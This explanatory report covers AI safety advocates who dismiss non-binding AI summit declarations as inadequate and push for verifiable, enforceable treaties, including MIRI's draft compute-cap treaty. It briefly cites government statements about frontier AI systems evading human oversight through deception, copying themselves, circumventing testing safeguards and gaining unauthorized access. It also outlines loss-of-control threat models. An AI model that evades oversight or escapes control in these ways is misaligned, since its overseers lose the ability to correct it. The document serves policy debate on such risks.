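# AI Safety Advocates Who Reject Summit Declarations and Demand Enforceable Treaties

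## What AI summit declarations commit governments and companies to

An AI summit declaration is a joint statement on artificial intelligence that governments issue at a summit or similar meeting. It has no legal force. The first came from the AI Safety Summit that the United Kingdom held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Declarations followed from Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and groups of governments issued two more texts in autumn 2026. Some AI safety advocates argue that no such declaration can prevent a catastrophe, and that governments need an enforceable treaty with ways to check compliance.

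Their argument depends on some distinctions in international law. A non-binding norm, also called soft law, is an agreed standard of conduct that no state or company has a legal duty to follow, though a government that ignores one may face political consequences. A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that join it under international law. The parties also need verification, such as inspections, monitoring and compulsory reporting, to find out whether one of them is cheating. Enforcement is what the parties do to a member or an outsider that breaks the rules, from sanctions to force.

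Two arms control treaties illustrate the difference between a binding commitment and an enforceable one. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It binds its members but has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme while a member. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has a standing organisation in The Hague whose inspectors visit chemical plants and weapons sites. Its members can suspend the rights of a state that violates it and take serious cases to the UN Security Council.

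A summit declaration is a political promise, even when it says that governments "commit" to something. A treaty normally has articles on how states join and when it enters into force. None of the summit texts described below has such articles or sets a penalty for a signatory that does nothing.

### The advocates

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer and researcher who has worked on the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s. He argues that superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, would almost certainly kill everyone if anyone built it with present methods. He made this case for general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he wrote with Nate Soares.

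The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, grew out of an institute that Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000. For most of its history, its staff did mathematical research on how to make AI safe. They came to doubt that this research would succeed in time and now work mainly on policy and public argument, including a draft treaty.

PauseAI is a protest and lobbying movement that Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, started in 2023. Its volunteers campaign for an international halt to training the most powerful general AI systems.

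Otto Barten founded the Existential Risk Observatory, a small nonprofit in Amsterdam, in 2021. It aims to bring the risk of human extinction, especially from AI, into public debate, and has published a treaty proposal.

### Bletchley and Seoul

The table shows whether the United States, China and the United Kingdom signed each text. The United States and China are home to most of the leading AI developers, and the United Kingdom started the summit series. The last two texts stayed open to new signatories, so their rows show the status as of 22 September and 10 November 2026.

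| Text | Date | United States | China | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | yes | yes | yes |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders) | May 2024 | yes | no | yes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | May 2024 | yes | no | yes |
| Paris summit statement | February 2025 | no | yes | no |
| New Delhi Declaration | February 2026 | yes | yes | yes |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | September 2026 | no | no | no |
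| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | November 2026 | no | no | yes |

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to the first text, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), and New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024. It concerns "frontier" AI, by which the governments meant general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. They wrote that there is "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from these models. The word "catastrophic" appears in none of the later texts. The governments named intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as the sources of danger.

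In the Bletchley Declaration, governments resolved to work together to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks, to support an international network of safety research, and to maintain a global dialogue. They would also build safety policies "across our countries", while recognising that approaches might differ with national circumstances and law. They encouraged developers to be transparent about plans to measure and limit harmful capabilities, but did not require it. The only date in the programme was for the next meeting, in 2024.

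That meeting, held in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, produced three government documents. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, reprints them. Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration and an annexed statement on safety science. They expressed support for AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, and declared a "shared ambition" to link the institutes' work in an international network.

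Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement the next day. It describes extreme risk in more detail than any other government text of the first three years. The ministers gave two examples of "severe" risks. A model might meaningfully help non-state actors make or use chemical or biological weapons. It might also "evade human oversight, including through safeguard circumvention, manipulation and deception", or copy itself without human permission. The ministers recognised their role in setting up domestic frameworks for such risks. They also planned to work with companies and researchers on thresholds, the points at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit.

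Sixteen companies made their own promises at Seoul, listed in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) from AGORA, an archive of AI governance documents. Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, the Technology Innovation Institute and G42 from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China, whose government had signed neither Seoul statement. More organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's page of the same title (2024).

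The companies described the commitments as voluntary, and they work as a procedure that each company runs on itself:

1. It assesses a model's risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
2. It sets thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated.
3. It explains which safeguards will keep the model within those thresholds, including security for unreleased model weights, the files that make up a trained model.
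4. It lays down in advance what it will do if a model reaches a threshold.

The last step contains the strongest promise in the document and the only promise in the series not to build something. "In the extreme", the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation can keep the risk below the threshold.

The commitments leave much to each company's discretion. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" that include its home government "as appropriate". It must explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments and academics help assess its risks. It may change its approach as the science develops if it publicly explains why. The only deadline was the summit in France, by which each company had to publish a safety framework on severe risks.

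### Paris and New Delhi

The statement from France's AI Action Summit, held on 10 and 11 February 2025, was mostly about access to AI, jobs, energy use, market concentration and "public interest" AI. The official text published by the office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission as signatories. ThePrint, an Indian news site, gave the same count and reported that the United States and the United Kingdom had refused to sign. Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations* put the number at 61 countries plus the same two organisations. Late signatures probably account for the difference.

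The Paris statement does not mention catastrophic or severe risk, or loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. In a short passage on trust and safety, the signatories "commend" the Bletchley and Seoul summits, "note the voluntary commitments launched there", and undertake to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity". Their firmest promise to govern AI was a reaffirmed commitment to start two United Nations initiatives, a Global Dialogue on AI governance and an independent scientific panel, which the UN General Assembly had already agreed to in its Global Digital Compact.

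A year later, the United States and the United Kingdom returned as signatories at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. Reported numbers of signatories vary because states kept joining. *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (News On AIR, 2026), from the Indian state broadcaster, reported 88 countries and international organisations on 21 February 2026. *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (IANS, 2026) reported 91 on 24 February, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala signed. By 31 May, the official list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) had 92 signatories, made up of 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development.

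Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the result as a "nonbinding agreement", and the declaration's wording confirms this. "Voluntary" occurs ten times in a few pages. The signatories typically "take note" of or "recognize" initiatives, mostly platforms, charters and playbooks for spreading the use of AI. On security, they recognize the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and the development of a "voluntary and non-binding" Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of technical tools, benchmarks and good practice. The word "risk" does not appear. The declaration does not require governments or companies to test a model, report an incident or limit what they build.

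### The two texts of autumn 2026

Seven months after the New Delhi summit, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a one-page appeal on frontier AI. It had the support of 22 leaders from 20 countries at its release on 21 September 2026, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). The names under the official text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), match that count because two of the 22 were from Finland and one, Ursula von der Leyen, signed as president of the European Commission. On 22 September, The Next Web's *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU* (2026) put the count at 21 countries and the Commission. France, Japan and India were not among the signatories, nor were the three governments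 in the table.

The leaders based their appeal on recent events, writing that capable AI systems had been "circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". They warned of "serious risks to safety and security" and stated that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control".

They "call for" action from three groups. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and evaluation by independent experts who have enough access to judge the risks. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. UN member states should start from the mechanisms they already have and "explore creating an international institution". It could set standards, "enable verification" and bring governments together when AI capabilities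 cross agreed thresholds.

None of the earlier declarations mentioned verification, and the New Delhi signatories described testing tools only as voluntary. The Call for Control goes further on both, but it leaves the decisions for later. A UN member could explore the idea of an institution, then drop it, and still have done what the leaders asked. Testing becomes mandatory only if a legislature or regulator requires it.

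The second text of the autumn came from a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron hosted at the Élysée Palace on 9 November 2026. It is separate from the Paris summit statement of 2025 and has different signatories, including companies as well as governments. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states that day (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society groups. The list of 10 November in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) has nine states, with Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom added, and nine companies, with the Japanese developer Sakana AI removed. Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI are on both lists. Google and Meta had not signed, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*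 (2026), and neither had the United States, although its Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

Here the signatories mostly bind themselves, using the word "commit". Governments, researchers and developers commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The framework pays particular attention to misuse for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and to "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". They agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. They also commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities". This last commitment depends on national rules, so it requires nothing in a country that has not set or recognised a standard.

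Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They promise "fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control", which covers training and internal use as well as public release. They will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Unlike the Seoul commitments, the document does not require a company to name a level of risk at which it would stop, and The Next Web pointed out that it also has no shared risk limits.

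Governments promise less than developers do. They commit to confidential channels for whistleblowers to report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. They only "recognize the need" for clear law on liability for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage. All signatories recognize the value of sharing timely information on serious incidents and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

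The published copies differ on verification. The Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) list it with transparency, incident reporting and risk management among the areas where participants saw an urgent need for "tangible and immediate results". The Canadian copy has the same sentence but omits "verification". The complete Dutch text uses the word only there, and none of the commitments that follow gives one government a way to check what another government, or a company in another country, is doing.

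## Why treaty advocates say declarations are not enough

The best-known statement of the advocates' position, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough* (2023), appeared in TIME on 29 March 2023, seven months before the Bletchley summit produced the first summit declaration. It responded to a new open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Yudkowsky respected the signatories and thought that a six-month moratorium "would be better than no moratorium", but he did not sign because he believed that the letter understated the danger and was "asking for too little to solve it".

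### No second try

The letter's signatories were worried about "human-competitive" intelligence. Yudkowsky thought the important question was what happens after AI becomes more intelligent than people. He argued that nobody could calculate in advance where the critical thresholds lay, so a laboratory might cross one without noticing. An AI beyond that point, he wrote, would probably not do what its makers wanted, and would not care about human or other sentient life. He thought people could in principle build such care into a machine, but that nobody knew how. He expected everyone on Earth to die if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like the conditions of 2023.

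Engineers usually learn from failure. With superhuman intelligence, he argued, "you do not get to learn from your mistakes, because you are dead". Researchers would have to get a new technology right on the first critical attempt, and he thought they were decades from being able to. It had taken more than sixty years to get from the first proposals for AI to the systems of 2023, and he argued that making superhuman AI safe, in the minimal sense that it does not kill everyone, "could very reasonably take at least half that long".

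That figure is a guess by analogy. The claim that there is no second try also depends on the first serious failure being fatal. If weaker systems fail first, in ways that people survive and that resemble the later danger, developers can learn from those failures. Yudkowsky's point about thresholds suggests he would answer that experience with systems below a critical level may not carry over to systems above it. He also wrote that OpenAI planned to have a future AI do the safety research, and that DeepMind had "no plan at all". The remark about DeepMind is now out of date because both companies have since published safety frameworks, although rules for when to stop are not a method for making superhuman AI safe.

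Yudkowsky wanted the moratorium on large training runs to be "indefinite and worldwide", with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Governments would shut down the large computer clusters and track every graphics chip sold. They would also cap the computing power anyone could use to train an AI, and lower the cap as better algorithms reduced the power needed. He considered one exemption, for systems trained solely on problems in biology, and said he would drop it at once if it complicated matters.

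Yudkowsky wanted no exceptions to the ban so that, if the United States moved first, China would see that it was not seeking an advantage. He called for immediate multinational agreements to keep the banned work from moving abroad, and was prepared to see them enforced by military means, though he did not use the word "treaty". He considered a six-month halt too little, so by his standard a declaration that halts nothing falls further short.

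### From the race to the demand for a treaty

The full case against declarations has four premises. Few advocates state all of them in one place.

1. States and companies are racing to build more capable AI, and none of them wants to slow down alone.
2. One defector is enough for a catastrophe.
3. A declaration neither changes the racers' incentives nor reveals cheating.
4. A declaration also reassures people and uses up political will that a treaty would need.

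The first three premises support the claim that declarations are not enough. They could all be true whether a declaration does some good or none. Only the last premise supports the claim that declarations are harmful.

At a protest outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters on 14 November 2026, former software engineer Zack M. Davis said that OpenAI would take the lead if only Anthropic slowed down, and that China would if only the United States did (Skai.gr, *«Φρένο» στην κούρσα της AI ζητούν διαδηλωτές έξω από την OpenAI*, 2026). Yudkowsky had described the same trap among researchers, many of whom feared a catastrophe but kept working because they believed others would go on if they quit.

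Treaty advocates argue mainly that a single developer breaking the rules is enough to cause disaster. According to Yudkowsky, superintelligence kills everyone no matter who builds it, so a rule protects people only while every capable developer follows it. With many other dangers, partial compliance still brings some safety. A river gets cleaner, for example, if nine of ten factories stop dumping waste into it.

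If superintelligence built by even one developer would be catastrophic, a voluntary promise works only if every developer keeps it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that ten developers could build superintelligence and that a promise gives each of them, independently, a 90% chance of holding back. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%. With three developers it is 73%. These advocates therefore care less about how many have signed a declaration than about who has not. A treaty that leaves out one capable state also fails. The premise will not persuade someone who thinks that the main dangers are misuse by criminals or survivable accidents, and who would find a promise that most companies keep well worth having.

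The advocates have a strong argument about cheating, because none of the summit declarations gives a government the means to detect another's secret training run. It is less clear whether a declaration can change incentives. Game theorists distinguish two situations that both look like a race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so a declaration alone has no effect. In an assurance game, each side would rather hold back if it trusted the other to do the same, and a public statement can build some of that trust.

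Yudkowsky's view of the danger suggests an assurance game, in which each side would stop if it trusted the others to stop. He wrote that "we all live or die as one", and a leader who believed this would gain nothing by winning the race. Some of the San Francisco protesters carried placards saying that nobody wins a race towards a cliff. On this view, the race continues because leaders either do not believe in the danger or do not trust their rivals to believe in it. Governments may reduce the disbelief by publicly acknowledging the danger. Distrust is harder to reduce with a statement, because a rival who promises to stop may be lying, and this is the better argument for verification.

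### Who says that declarations do harm

Treaty advocates more often imply than state that declarations create false assurance, the belief that a danger is being handled when the measures taken do not reduce it. Yudkowsky came close to this argument in 2023, when he wrote that people who react sensibly to the danger should "not be told that a six-month moratorium is going to fix it". But he was objecting to overselling the moratorium, which he called "an improvement on the margin" in the same article.

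Nate Soares, his later co-author, was similarly restrained just before the Bletchley summit. The British government had asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies, and Soares reviewed the results in *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit Company Policy Requests and Responses* (2023). He thought most of the government's requests were fine. He found none of the companies' policies close to adequate, but thought some were clearly better than others and most were better than denying the risk.

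The claim is clearer in a dispute from the same month over responsible scaling policies, the company plans that became the model for the Seoul commitments. Siméon Campos, a French AI safety researcher, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023) that these policies gave a rosy and somewhat misleading picture of the risks and let companies oversell what they delivered. He was criticizing corporate policy, and his argument applies to government declarations only to the extent that the public believes the declarations offer protection.

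In its *2024 Communications Strategy*, MIRI predicted that ordinary bargaining would turn laws meant to prevent extinction into ineffective compromises, so it decided to ask openly for a worldwide halt to frontier AI development. This is a reason to avoid spending political effort on half-measures, but it does not show that half-measures are worse than doing nothing.

The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had proposed that on-site inspectors test their systems. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Mark Brakel (2026), FLI's global director of policy, welcomed this but insisted that such steps "absolutely must not include governments building a liability shield for these companies". If a government protected companies from lawsuits in exchange for inspections, the public could end up with less protection than before. A declaration without such a bargain would not cause that harm.

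To prove the general claim, an advocate would have to show that a declaration displaced a law or treaty that governments would otherwise have adopted. The United Kingdom, which began the summit series, is the obvious place to look. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, complained in February 2026 that the government had promised to make AI safety a priority but had produced "no new legislation, not even a consultation". His complaint is equally consistent with the false-assurance argument and with the possibility that the government would have avoided legislation anyway.

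### PauseAI and the summits

PauseAI wanted a summit before any government had announced one. *Why we need AI Safety Summits*, which PauseAI wrote before the 2025 Paris summit, describes a summit as the movement's primary goal. It argues that countries are in a race like the one between companies, so a pause has to be international, and that this requires a treaty, which negotiators have to meet in person to write. PauseAI concluded that "the only way to achieve a true pause is through a summit" and cited environmental treaties as precedents. The British government announced the Bletchley meeting five weeks after the first PauseAI protest, though the timing does not show that the protest had any influence.

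PauseAI noted that the Bletchley summit was small, with about a hundred people invited, and had not led to a binding treaty. It credited the summit with getting governments to acknowledge AI's risks and with leading to the two follow-up meetings.

PauseAI was less positive about the Seoul summit. It considered the early plan for a "virtual mini summit" unambitious, and some ministers did not intend to go. On 13 May 2024, a week before the summit, its members protested to persuade ministers to attend and to start negotiating a treaty for a pause. The summit instead produced a new ministerial statement and promises from sixteen companies to publish safety policies. PauseAI said of the companies' promises, "Previous voluntary commitments were ignored."

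PauseAI also criticized China's exclusion from the international network of AI safety institutes, which the United States first convened in San Francisco in November 2024. It called the exclusion a missed opportunity because relations between the two countries matter most for AI safety.

Before the Paris summit, PauseAI doubted that it would produce the regulation the group wanted. France had dropped "Safety" from the summit's title and made safety one of five tracks. The summit's leader, Anne Bouverot, had dismissed "alarmist discourse" and compared AI with calculators. PauseAI's *Next International Protest* called for demonstrations in 18 cities between 7 and 11 February 2025, including Paris, New York, Kinshasa and Melbourne. The organisers asked delegates to work on global treaties against serious and existential risks, and to plan international bodies that could enforce them. The summit's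 statement contained no such treaties and no plans for enforcement bodies.

A year later the movement used the first declaration to criticize its successors. PauseAI Global's *AI Summits Need to Take Safety Seriously Again* (2026), a petition started two weeks before the New Delhi summit, quoted the Bletchley signatories' warning of catastrophic harm and contrasted it with the Paris summit, where "safety was sidelined by economic interests". It also quoted Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, who said of Paris that "it almost felt like they were trying to undo Bletchley". The petition gathered almost 3,900 signatures.

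The petitioners asked delegations at New Delhi to advocate binding safety standards that are "verifiable and enforceable". They also wanted delegations to support red lines, meaning bans on AI systems whose risks are unacceptable, such as those that improve themselves without control, systematically deceive people or help to make biological weapons. This was less than PauseAI's usual demand, since they asked when development must halt but did not call for a general pause. Their use of the Bletchley text also weakens the case that declarations do harm, because a government's admission of catastrophic risk gave campaigners a standard by which to criticise later summits.

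PauseAI then turned to the companies. On 28 February 2026, a week after the New Delhi summit, more than 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to PauseAI (2026), which called it the largest protest specifically about AI so far. They wanted the chief executives of the leading developers to publicly support a pause as a first step towards binding international regulation. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already said he would support a pause in principle. The statements the organisers wanted would also be voluntary, but they would name a pause as the measure.

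### Reactions to the texts of 2026

In *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("Seven chakras and zero constraint for AI"), the French AI safety group Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA) objected to the New Delhi Declaration because it relied on goodwill. CeSIA argued that voluntary principles were bound to be abandoned, circumvented or ignored. It proposed an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Such an agency could set common red lines and verify that states kept them. CeSIA acknowledged the obvious differences between nuclear technology and data centres, but thought some methods of control would transfer.

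CeSIA was also unhappy with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November. According to a headline in The Next Web, the group thought it "lacks teeth". Other safety researchers supported the text, including LawZero, the research organisation of the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. Supporters of a voluntary text may also want a treaty, so the disagreement is more about the text's value as a first step than about the final goal.

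FLI was warmer about the appeals of late September. Its president, Anthony Aguirre, responded to a whole week of them around the opening of the UN General Assembly, the leaders' Call for Control of Frontier AI Models among them, and described the groundswell as "inspiring". Calls for pacing and coordination were welcome, wrote Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, but the urgency of the situation required "practical solutions". He wanted every country to do four things at once:

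- license AI systems before development and again before release, on condition that companies guarantee they are safe and controllable;
- make companies liable for harm, and executives criminally liable if it is significant;
- halt work on the most dangerous capabilities, especially recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI;
- shut companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements out of the national market.

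All four are national laws that a government could pass without waiting for a treaty. That matters because President Trump had rejected any international scheme to govern AI that week, as FLI noted in the same statement. But while a country can use national rules to keep an unsafe product out of its market, it cannot use them to stop a foreign company from training a dangerous model abroad. Brakel addressed this problem four days later, in his response to the Call for Control itself. He called the leaders' proposal for an international institution and the companies' offer of inspections "excellent first steps". He argued that countries should now press companies to limit recursive self-improvement, and should invest in hardware that can verify a future agreement between China and the United States.

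Other campaigners wanted Trump and President Xi Jinping to negotiate a treaty that bans the development of superintelligence. About 150 people protested for this in San Francisco on 14 November, Skai.gr reported, citing the news agency AFP. Michaël Trazzi, founder of the Stop The AI Race movement, organised the protest ahead of a meeting between the two leaders in Shenzhen.

Trazzi's movement and PauseAI's French counterpart, Pause IA, called a march in Paris for the same day. Boero (2026), in *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris*, described it as a call for an international treaty to stop the AI race. L'Agenda Militant Indépendant's *Grande marche à Paris pour un traité sur l’IA* listed a route from the American embassy to the Chinese embassy, ending at the Trocadéro, where the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948. That declaration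 was not binding, and the UN took another 18 years to adopt the two covenants that turned most of it into treaty law.

### How far the rejection goes

The groups differ in how far they dismiss summit declarations. FLI's officers welcomed the leaders' appeals and asked for more. PauseAI has little faith in voluntary promises, but it needs the summits because it regards them as the place where governments could negotiate a pause. CeSIA dismisses voluntary principles as a means of control and wants an inspectorate instead.

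Even MIRI, which holds that nothing less than a worldwide halt will do, suggests a path to a treaty that begins with a joint commitment by the United States and China and with voluntary disclosures, neither of which would be legally binding. Unlike the existing declarations, these steps would begin a plan that ends in verification and enforcement. The plan is hard to reconcile with the strongest form of the false-assurance argument, because if every soft commitment used up the political will for a binding one, MIRI's first steps would make the later binding ones less likely.

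## What the proposed treaties would require and how they would be enforced

In November 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), with fifteen articles and commentary. The team offers the text as an example to negotiate over and calls its numbers guesses. The parties would promise not to develop superintelligence, let anyone in their territory develop it, or permit work that brings it materially closer.

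### Limits on training

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity", which inspectors could hardly test for. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit AI by what it can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They limit computation instead, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic).

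| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Advance report, and written approval from US and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Post-training above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Banned |
| Any training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Banned |

Post-training is further training of an existing model, and here it includes all new training of models that predate the agreement. Governments cannot recall the many older models that developers have released publicly, but they can stop companies from using large computers to improve them.

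In the monitored band, developers must hand over their code, open their data to supervised checks and use only techniques on an approved list. Officials can pause a training run if the model shows worrying abilities. They can also exempt work they consider safe, such as training for self-driving cars or medicine, even above the cap.

The cap would be less than a tenth of the computation used to train GPT-4. GPT-4 took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train, and by 2025 about 30 models had passed that mark, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement. Companies could keep running their existing models. Scher and colleagues chose a low cap because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and because better algorithms produce more capable models with the same computation.

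### Control of chips and research

Governments would enforce these limits mainly by controlling hardware. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips would have to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares such a cluster to one at a well-funded university laboratory. Each government would register its clusters within 120 days and update the list at least every 90 days. Owners would keep their chips, but some would have to move them to a larger site and use them remotely. Inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and rerun a sample of the declared work. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

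The size of the cluster limit follows from the training limits. An H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. Suppose that someone runs 16 of them at 40% of their capacity:

- Speed: 16 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second.
- Time to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP: about 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days.
- Time to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP: about 160 million seconds, or five years.

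The owner of an undeclared cluster could thus pass the monitoring threshold in under three weeks, but would need years to reach the ban threshold of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Scher and colleagues calculate 7.3 days and two years, because they assume 50% utilisation and less precise arithmetic, which the chip does about twice as fast. At the speed they assume, ten such clusters working together would reach the ban threshold in only 73 days. The draft therefore treats clusters that work together as one, and restricts research into training methods that work across scattered sites.

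New chips are easier to track than existing ones because few companies make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures about 90% of the most advanced processors, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that makes a machine needed to produce them. Officials would track each AI chip from the factory to a declared site. Countries outside the agreement generally could not buy AI chips or the equipment to make them, which would give them a reason to join. China's growing chip industry makes these controls less complete.

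The research rules go further than anything in the summit declarations. They cover research into more efficient ways to train general-purpose AI, better AI chips and methods that would defeat verification. An international office would decide which of this research to monitor and which nobody may do, fund, teach or publish. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track their employment and place auditors in high-risk organisations to check compliance.

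### Who decides, and how a country leaves

An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. A technical body under it would run the monitoring. The head of that body could tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

A country that suspects cheating can ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to the suspected site. The host must grant access within 24 hours of the Council's call, and no party has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. But the Council must agree unanimously, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention is stronger because an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its Executive Council vote to stop it, and the suspected state has no vote.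 MIRI's draft partly makes up for the veto by giving both powers all the monitoring data and letting each gather its own intelligence, and using the veto would also look like an admission of cheating.

A party can withdraw on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. During that year, it must disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment or send them abroad to a place the Council approves. For the United States or China, this would mean giving up most of the AI computing on its soil, and the other parties could make it comply only through sanctions or force. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem and cite North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and pursued its weapons despite UN sanctions. They mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters, but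 leave them out of the draft.

### Other drafts with a cap

An earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), set the cap at 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, a thousandth of MIRI's. The parties would review the cap at least once a year in Geneva. A single H100 at 40% utilisation would pass it in about a month. Inspectors looking for clusters would miss a single chip, so a cap this low is much harder to enforce. PauseAI's proposal has a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, ten times MIRI's cap.

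*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same training limits as MIRI's November draft. It also has the same cluster limit of 16 H100s, twice the level that the book describes as clearly safe. The main difference is that a council of 15 states, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, would govern. The council could order a challenge inspection by majority vote, so no country could block one alone. The United States and China might find that harder to accept than a system that gave them a veto.

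### A treaty that waits for a trigger

The Existential Risk Observatory wants a treaty that would leave most AI development alone until it becomes too dangerous. In TIME in November 2024, it argued that many people would find an immediate global pause politically unpalatable because human-level AI might still be a long way off. Under its Conditional AI Safety Treaty, countries including at least the United States and China would agree to halt potentially unsafe training once AI safety institutes decided that AI had come too close to loss of control.

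The following March, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) added a procedure for deciding when development must pause. The institutes would set a compute threshold, but crossing it would only lead to closer scrutiny. The institutes or other public bodies would then test the model at intervals during development, with access to its inner workings. Accredited auditors would examine the developer's security and risk management. If the institutes found the risk unacceptable, the government concerned would have to make the developer pause. Ideally, the rules would also cover military models and any international laboratory.

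This treaty would be less burdensome than MIRI's if danger is far off or easy to see, but it would fail if the institutes recognised the danger too late. Scholefield and colleagues themselves call AI model testing an immature science. Small changes in a test's wording can alter a model's score, and nobody can list every way a model might cause harm. They quote the UK's institute as saying that tests cannot certify a system as safe.

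The Observatory suggested in TIME that developers might have to show a loss-of-control risk below 0.002% (one in 50,000) a year, which it described as the accepted limit for nuclear reactors. Reactor engineers can estimate such odds from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but no comparable record exists for loss of control over AI.

Scholefield and colleagues also leave unclear what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. They write that the institutes should be convinced that a model does *not* pose an unacceptable risk, but they require a pause if the institutes determine that it *does*. An institute that cannot tell would have to stop the model under the first rule but not under the second. Because current tests are weak, inconclusive results may be the norm. The institutes also have a conflict of interest. For security reasons, an institute may be able to examine in depth only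 models from its own country, and its government may not want a national champion to stop.

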